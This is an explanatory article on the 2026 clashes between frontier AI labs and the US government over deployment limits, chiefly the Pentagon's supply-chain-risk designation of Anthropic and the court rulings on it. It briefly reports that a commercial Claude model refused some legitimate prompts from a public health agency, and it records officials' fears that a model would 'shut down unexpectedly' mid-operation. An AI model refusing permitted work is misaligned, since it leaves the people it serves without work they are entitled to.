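# Public disputes between frontier AI labs and governments over safety limits

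## What are deployment limits, and who can set them?

A deployment limit is a restriction on who may use an AI model, for what purposes, or from what date. Many of these limits are set by frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2026 these companies and the United States government clashed openly over several limits. The Department of Defense (which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, and is "the Pentagon" below) punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on military use of its model, Claude. A few months later, federal officials pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict new models that they wanted to release.

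The two conflicts concerned different kinds of limit. A use limit restricts what a customer may do with a model it already has. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, bars customers from generating spam or fake reviews with Claude. A use limit can also set conditions. A landlord may use Claude to rank rental applications, but a qualified person must review the ranking before anyone acts on it, and applicants must be told that AI was involved. A release limit restricts when a lab makes a model available, and to whom. Within its GPT-5.6 family, for example, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users Luna and kept the stronger Sol for its more expensive plans.

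A lab can enforce a release limit by not giving someone access. A use limit is harder to enforce because it has to work after the customer has the model, and how well it works depends a good deal on where it is implemented.

### The layers at which a limit can sit

The innermost layer is the model's training. A lab can train a model to decline certain requests, whoever makes them. Anthropic trains its general models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude. But the company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", as *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out. Limits set in training can therefore differ by customer, and the published constitution doesn't show which ones a military model has.

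A lab can run filters and monitoring software around the model that check activity as it happens, block some outputs and alert staff to possible misuse. If Anthropic's staff suspect a customer of a violation, they may warn it, slow its access or cut it off. Customers in some fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences, can apply for adjusted filters. Technical limits like these can also block legitimate use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

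A lab's usage policy, the contract terms that state its use limits, covers conduct that software may be unable to recognise, such as what the landlord does with the ranking afterwards. Anthropic reserves the right to write different terms for government customers, and has done so for the Pentagon. The public policy forbids weapons design and battlefield management. The Pentagon's version, as of January 2026, allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

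A government can also negotiate limits directly with a lab, in a contract. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the American approach to military AI as "regulation by contract", in which the rules increasingly come from bargains with individual vendors and bind only the parties who signed. The terms a vendor can insist on depend on how the government buys. The most common route treats AI as ordinary software on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was instead an "other transaction", which falls outside the main federal rulebook for purchasing. The parties to such an agreement have whatever safeguards and dispute procedures they negotiated, within the limits of federal law. When a model reaches soldiers inside another company's product,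 as Claude did through the software firm Palantir, the relevant terms may be in a private agreement between the two companies.

A contract's wording also affects who interprets its limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to name the forbidden uses. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced in February 2026, permits all lawful purposes and defines its restrictions largely by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. Tillipman argues that this second form makes the government the first and often the only interpreter of its own limits, because a contractor's remedies arrive months or years after the contested use. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later changes them. This provision would constrain the Pentagon if it holds, but OpenAI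 has published only extracts of the contract, and Tillipman seems right that outsiders can't assess the provision without the full text.

A statute binds every lab and customer within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that labs sign contracts submitting to outside supervision. It concedes that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a lab told to halt years of work can withdraw, restructure or move abroad. The paper still favours starting with contracts, to build expertise while legislators write the law.

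Some government rules that look like statutes are internal policy. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, stresses that this is true of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, which are systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The department can rewrite the directive, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Congress requires only that the Secretary report and explain any change within 30 days. The directive also doesn't ban such weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, described it as a framework under which senior military leaders review weapons and potentially approve them.

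### What a lab can enforce on a customer's own systems

Once a model runs on systems that the customer controls, the lab can no longer control most of these layers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over the sanctions against it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), set out the undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further role in deployment. It can't read the prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down the model. A monitoring tool runs alongside Claude Gov and scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't intervene. The court called the usage policy in this setting "a purely contractual limit". Pentagon officials had earlier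 justified their sanctions partly on the grounds that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but by August the government had backed away from claiming that the company had such access.

Training is the only layer of limits that is part of the model itself. Whatever Anthropic trained into Claude Gov before delivery stays there, because a deployed model doesn't change on its own. But the lab has to get the training right in advance, since it can't patch the model as it would ordinary software. It must train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test before anyone uses it in operations. So a customer who dislikes the refusals trained into a model can presumably decline to adopt it.

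Contracts and statutes still bind the customer, but a court or another outside authority has to enforce them, and somebody first has to notice the breach. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, in the same interview as Toh, said she didn't really understand how Anthropic would monitor for mass surveillance. Many commercial data brokers might, for example, build their systems on Claude without anyone intending to create a surveillance tool. If the lab did discover a breach, it could terminate the contract. Tillipman objects that by then the prohibited use has already happened, and she cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude running until the administration had a replacement.

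OpenAI tried to avoid this position by hosting the model itself. It says the Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud, and that it does not install them on "edge" devices, such as a drone that has to work without a connection. It also says that it runs the filters and can update them, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved. Tillipman thinks this architecture may be the most meaningful protection available, since it can stop a prohibited use as it happens. But she considers it unresolved which provision would prevail if the filters blocked a lawful use under a contract that permits all lawful uses. In a January 2026 memo, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon would want the lawful use to go ahead. Hosting the model gives OpenAI the technical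 ability to enforce a limit, but it is much less clear whether it has the contractual right to do so against the Pentagon's wishes.

### Prior standards and public contestation

A limit at any of these layers can come from a rule that predates the disagreement or from the disagreement itself.

A prior standard is a rule with four features:

- Published beforehand: a lab can read it before its own case arises, and plan accordingly.
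- General: it applies to all comparable firms.
- Reasoned: whoever issues it explains what harm it addresses and why the line falls where it does.
- Reviewable: a court or another independent body can examine both the rule and its application.

In public contestation, a firm and a state settle a limit through open conflict, using statements, threats, sanctions and lawsuits. The limit is set only at the end of the conflict, and it directly binds only the parties involved. They may give reasons along the way, though often in social media posts, and a court reviews the limit only if somebody sues.

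Most of the instruments in use in 2026 had only some of the four features. A lab's usage policy is public, but it binds only that lab's customers, and the lab can revise it. Hegseth's January memo was general, because it required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. But the Pentagon was itself a party to the talks with Anthropic, and it issued the memo months after they had begun.

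President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is a harder case because it is general, like a prior standard, but lacks a published test and a dependable route to review. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order is public and open to every developer, but labs can't look up the threshold. They can ask officials whether a model of theirs is covered, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate". The order also expressly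 rules out mandatory licensing and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Disputes over deployment limits also take place within the law. Congress had long ago set the steps the Secretary must take before excluding a supplier from sensitive military systems as a "supply chain risk", the label the Pentagon applied to Anthropic. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. A judge could check whether the punishment followed those steps. Neither side could cite comparable rules on the original question of whether a lab may sell a model to the military and forbid its use for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

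### Disputes in two directions

Either the government or the company may want the tighter limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes a dispute of each kind, both involving Anthropic and less than five months apart. In February, Anthropic wanted a tighter limit on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon wanted it removed. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released days earlier, and the company complied by shutting both off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

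OpenAI's case later that month was milder, and it is less clear who set the limit. The company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group consisted of around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company described the arrangement as voluntary. Labs do restrict releases on their own initiative. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

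The state also had two different roles in these disputes. When the dispute was about military use, it was a customer objecting to a supplier's terms, though it could punish the supplier in ways no ordinary buyer can. It acted as a regulator in disputes over releases, deciding what other people could have.

When the disputes began, no binding federal standard settled the questions of military use or model release. On military use, the Congressional Research Service wrote in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, and the Pentagon could change its own directives. On release, Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. He did so in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters, and nothing binding had replaced the order.

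Limits that come out of a public dispute and limits written in advance can be compared on legitimacy, speed and capture. Legitimacy concerns who has the authority to set a limit and what procedure they follow. Speed is how soon a limit becomes binding and how soon the matter is settled. Capture is the risk that regulated companies steer a limit toward their own interests and away from the public's.

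## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

For most of 2025 the Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions without treating them as a security problem. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using the model since 2024. In an August 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic.

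The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its use limits and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it believed that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to be used in them and that the consequences of a mistake were too grave. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it hadn't accepted.

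The objection to surveillance was partly technical too, since Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei's main point was that the law already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do it for everyone. Better models would make this problem worse, even though they would weaken the case against autonomous weapons.

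From December 4, 2025, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They politely exchanged draft contract language for three months. In January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He offered several times to help the Pentagon replace Claude if it preferred another supplier.

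Hegseth's January 9 memo made a compromise harder to reach because its "any lawful use" requirement turned a concession to Anthropic into an exception to department policy. Amodei published a long essay the same month that called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Reporters quoted Hegseth as saying the department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both negotiators complained about the "noise".

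### The ultimatum and the sanctions

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He didn't suggest that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

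Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The Pentagon could depend on Claude and still distrust Anthropic, but it couldn't carry out both threats at once, since one would remove Claude from military systems and the other would keep it there. Perhaps Hegseth hadn't settled on either and mainly wanted to pressure Anthropic to agree.

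Anthropic received a new draft from the Pentagon on the night of February 25. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the draft was framed as a compromise, but that its legal wording would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, though he said the company wanted to keep serving the military with the two limits in place.

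At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

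The paperwork followed the announcements. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each invoking a different procurement law, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). The letters were narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation applied only to their use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that military contractors could keep using it for other work.

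### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's replies

The Pentagon argues from the principle that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, because elected leaders, unlike a software company, answer to voters for those decisions. Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

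Michael argued that the threat of a veto was concrete. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. His memo described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the two restrictions. But the two accounts may well describe the same offer to grant exceptions on request, which Anthropic could see as flexibility even if an officer under attack would see it as having to call a company for permission.

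Anthropic replied that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Its limits covered broad types of use. The distinction is fair, but banning a lawful type of use is still a veto over that type. Calling it a veto was an exaggeration mainly because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban on Claude Gov.

The Pentagon also said it didn't want to do the things Anthropic wanted to forbid. According to the German broadcaster DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. The department also denied any intention of taking humans out of targeting decisions. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on its plans. But Fortune noted that the two sides might be defining "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. Amodei's leading example was the analysis of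 location records sold legally by a data broker, which may not be mass surveillance as the Pentagon uses the term.

The government also objected to depending on a product that its maker keeps replacing. Michael described Claude as a "black box" in which a hostile company could hide biases, and whose behaviour might drift as Anthropic introduced new data. After backing away from its claim about models already in use, the government argued that Anthropic might quietly train its own moral and policy judgments into the next model.

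This argument did better on appeal. In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld one of the two designations in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority stressed that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

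Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests every new model before using it, with prompts that mimic its real work. The refusals that the government cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and didn't involve Claude Gov. Testing doesn't remove the risk entirely, because evaluators can try only the situations they think of. The same is true of every lab's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box", but Anthropic was the lab that the Pentagon had stopped trusting.

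The Pentagon's best evidence for that distrust was an incident during a military operation overseas. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, in a comment to a software vendor that supports the department. The D.C. Circuit described the episode as a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The California court gave the episode much less weight, noting that the government's record didn't include what the executive was worried about, that Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and that Amodei confirmed before the sanctions that Anthropic had no objection.

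Michael described the use in his own memo as "clearly permitted" under the existing contract, so the incident is hard to read as an attempted veto. Still, a commander who learned that the supplier was asking questions during an operation could reasonably want an alternative. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

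At its strongest, the Pentagon's case includes good reasons to buy from several labs and respectable reasons to drop Anthropic altogether, which Amodei had offered to help it do. Those reasons don't justify ordering every military contractor to end all commerce with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

### How publicity narrowed the room for a deal

Negotiations continued after the sanctions began. Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo on March 2, and Hegseth had signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He added that he hoped the new text would work, because he was running out of time.

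Scholars of international crises use the term audience cost for the damage to a leader's standing with supporters when the leader backs down from a public position. The prospect of this damage can help a negotiator, because a threat is more credible when abandoning it would be embarrassing. It also shrinks the range of acceptable deals. Two sides might privately prefer some compromise to no deal, but once each has taken a public stand, the embarrassment of retreating makes that compromise worth less to them, and one or both may then prefer to walk away.

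In December, when the drafts were private, either side could have changed a clause without anyone noticing. By the end of February, Amodei had publicly refused on grounds of conscience, and Anthropic's employees and customers knew it as the safety-minded lab. Hegseth had written that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered and will never waver", and that his decision was final. Fortune reported that the Pentagon had also called Amodei a liar with a God complex while the two sides were still exchanging drafts. If they had reached an agreement on March 4, each man would have had to explain to his own side why he had settled.

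Matters got worse that day when The Information, a technology news site, published an internal message that Amodei had written to Anthropic's staff on the night of the sanctions. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement as "safety theater" and suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump. On March 5, Amodei apologised for the tone, said the message no longer reflected his views, and described the recent talks with the Pentagon as productive. Anthropic sued four days later.

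None of this proves that publicity killed the deal. "Very close" may have been a negotiator's encouragement, and a difference of a few words can be substantial. Anthropic complained that the legal phrasing in the February draft made the safeguards ineffective. The government also interpreted the email differently, arguing in court that it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if it had been punishing the company for speaking out.

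Rita Lin, the judge in California, was not persuaded. She saw the government negotiating quietly by email while punishing Anthropic in public, and thought it plausible that it would have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over. Her reading fits the idea of audience costs fairly well, since officials can want a contract and still be unwilling to be seen giving way to get it. But Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" predates most of the publicity, and the Pentagon would have had trouble dropping that demand even in private.

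### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the sanctions against Anthropic. OpenAI listed three uses that it would not allow:

- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons systems
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring

The first two closely match the limits that Anthropic had just been punished for keeping. But the contract's wording is weaker than the list. It forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy allows senior officials to approve such weapons, which leaves unclear whether the model could direct the weapons they approve. Similarly, the ban on automated decisions covers only those that existing rules already require a human to approve.

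OpenAI argues that its cloud-only arrangement closes the gap because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. But a weapon with a network link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre, and OpenAI's filters and staff would have to catch that case.

The original surveillance terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, with existing law as the standard. Within days, on March 2, OpenAI announced additional language that prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

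The amendment addresses the loophole Amodei had described four days earlier, at least for deliberate surveillance. It would help less against the unintended surveillance tools that worried Kat Duffy. It also suggests that the Pentagon could accept much of what Anthropic wanted on surveillance if it could present the terms as a restatement of existing law. OpenAI's new language begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", and the company said the department already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal. Anthropic had argued openly that the law was inadequate, so the same concession to Anthropic would have looked like a defeat for the Pentagon.

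OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the agreement, "as with any contract", but that it doesn't expect that to happen. Tillipman's objection that termination comes after the forbidden use applies here too, and the lab would lose its customer. After February 27, a lab would also have to consider whether the Pentagon might retaliate if it left. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked it to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab.

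OpenAI's better protection is its control of the hosting and the filters. But in complaining about Anthropic, Pentagon officials had said they feared a vendor that could interfere in the middle of an operation. Anthropic couldn't do this, whereas OpenAI can update its filters while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about whether a supplier would agree to "all lawful purposes" than whether it had the technical power to obstruct.

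Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement by late February and Google was close to one, according to Common Dreams, citing the New York Times. Hegseth's memo required the "any lawful use" clause in both companies' contracts, and Amodei said the Pentagon would deal only with labs that accepted it. So xAI had presumably agreed to that standard before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's published extracts show that a lab could sign the clause and still negotiate further terms, so the clause alone isn't enough to determine what xAI or Google accepted.

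### The removal of Claude and the cost to Anthropic

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Later that month Lin blocked the sanctions challenged in her court, but her order explicitly left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

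Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the move was complete, Vincent reported. Work on Maven, the Palantir system that military staff use for intelligence and targeting, had switched "months ago". He said its users preferred the newer OpenAI models to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and no independent comparison accompanied the claim. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

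Civilian agencies moved faster, although Trump's order to them was only a social media post. Within a week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others had cut off access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the whole government, had suspended it on a shared AI platform. Wiley noted in its account of the litigation that the administration had issued no government-wide instructions for carrying out the order.

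The commercial damage is harder to measure. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the sanctions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Defense News reported that by September the company was saying the designation had already cost it billions in business.

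The earlier figure was a forecast of what would happen if every sanction stayed in force, and the March injunction suspended most of them. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, since the growth came after she had blocked the sanctions, and growth doesn't show what the company would have earned without them. It seems safe to say that Anthropic lost government business and some private customers. The total is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company had an interest in the figure because it was trying to win a lawsuit and had a stock-market listing coming up.

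As of September, the Pentagon was still arguing that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes", the term that began the dispute, and Lin's rulings left it free to choose suppliers who agree. But Hegseth's memo imposes the "any lawful use" clause only on his own department's contracts, not on purchases by civilian agencies.

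## What have the courts decided about the Pentagon's sanctions?

Anthropic filed two legal challenges on March 9, 2026. A federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The courts disagreed about why the government acted, although each was judging a designation that Hegseth had signed on March 3.

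### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Only the Pentagon can use 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (the "military statute"), which Congress passed because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The head of any covered agency can use 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the "government-wide statute"). Officials had hardly ever used either law, and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, knew of only one publicly reported use before the Anthropic case.

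| | Military statute (§ 3252) | Government-wide statute (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | the Pentagon's national security systems | an agency's information technology more broadly |
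| Advance notice to the supplier | not in the statute | required, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Where the supplier can sue | federal district court | only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

A designation under either law keeps a supplier out of certain government work but doesn't make the product illegal or stop private customers from buying it. Under the military statute, the Pentagon can exclude a company from supplying systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command or weapons. Under the government-wide statute, an agency can refuse to contract with the company and can forbid its other contractors to use the company's products in their work for that agency. The 2018 act also provides for exclusion orders that could reach all federal contracts, but Wiley noted in the spring that the government had issued no such order against Anthropic.

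Anthropic had to challenge the government-wide designation in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review it. The company challenged the military designation in the district court in California, along with two sanctions that went much further: Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

### The California ruling

On March 26, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked all three sanctions before her. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but didn't ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, meaning she saw no dispute of fact that needed a trial.

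To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the sanctions. The government could still win by showing that it would have imposed them anyway. Lin found direct evidence of motive in Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. She also saw it as a sign of retaliation that officials had announced the punishment on social media before anyone had made the findings the law requires.

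The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin pointed out that the two use limits had been in place for two years, and that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers also said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that if this was the concern, Anthropic couldn't have avoided the sanctions by signing.

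This last step seems weaker than the rest. Officials might have treated the refusal as a sign that they couldn't trust the company, and Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that the company could have avoided the sanctions by signing. The breadth of the sanctions is better evidence of a wish to punish, since cutting off civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business did little to protect military systems.

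The government also argued that it deserved the leeway courts give it when it manages its own employees and contractors. Lin held that the government had gone well beyond managing a contract and would lose even with that leeway. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by failing to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so it had to provide both beforehand unless there was an urgent reason not to. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Earlier notice could have made a difference, because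 the company could have explained that it had no way to disable Claude during an operation.

Lin relied here on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. In that case the Pentagon had listed Hesai, a technology company, as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that, without a specific need for urgency, the government should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it.

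The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The government asked the court to assume that Hegseth couldn't have meant what he wrote, but Lin declined. Hegseth, as head of the department, had declared the ban "effective immediately", and he could enforce it quietly by giving no new work to firms that ignored it. The government's lawyers had also refused to agree to an order blocking the ban.

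That left the designation under the military statute. Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an operational veto, and that seeking such a veto met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin read the definition as covering covert acts such as sabotage or hidden code. On that reading, a supplier doesn't become a potential "adversary" by openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly.

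She also found serious faults in how the Pentagon had reached its decision:

- The Pentagon prepared its justification and issued the designation within two business days of Hegseth's public order.
- Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record discussed any alternative. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion that the statute requires.
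- Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.
- Michael's claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation was missing from his second declaration to the court, a week after his first.

Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, because the company hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But she could bar agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and came without due process. A separate claim under a law that limits agency sanctions failed against five bodies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had taken only interim steps. All claims failed against a few agencies that had done nothing to carry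 out the order, such as the Social Security Administration.

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation and the contractor ban set aside. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, disagreed with the result but accepted her point that invoking national security can't end judicial review.

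### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the Washington case, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the government-wide designation while it considered the case. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the panel called the questions "novel and difficult" and accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, and chose to hear the case quickly instead. The exclusion therefore stayed in force under one statute after Lin had blocked it under the other.

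On September 25, the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. A central issue was what it means to "manipulate" a product. The statute's list of threats uses "maliciously" to qualify the adding of unwanted functions, but doesn't use the word with "manipulate". The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a covered risk, relying on Claude's built-in refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation.

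On this reading, a supplier can pose a supply chain risk by openly building in restrictions it considers responsible. Anthropic later petitioned for a rehearing, objecting that the rule applies "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

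Both readings have some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although its earlier law said "adversary", which suggests it wanted to cover more people. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the examples before it. The majority's reading is also hard to limit, since every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint and warns of greater uncertainty for contractors.

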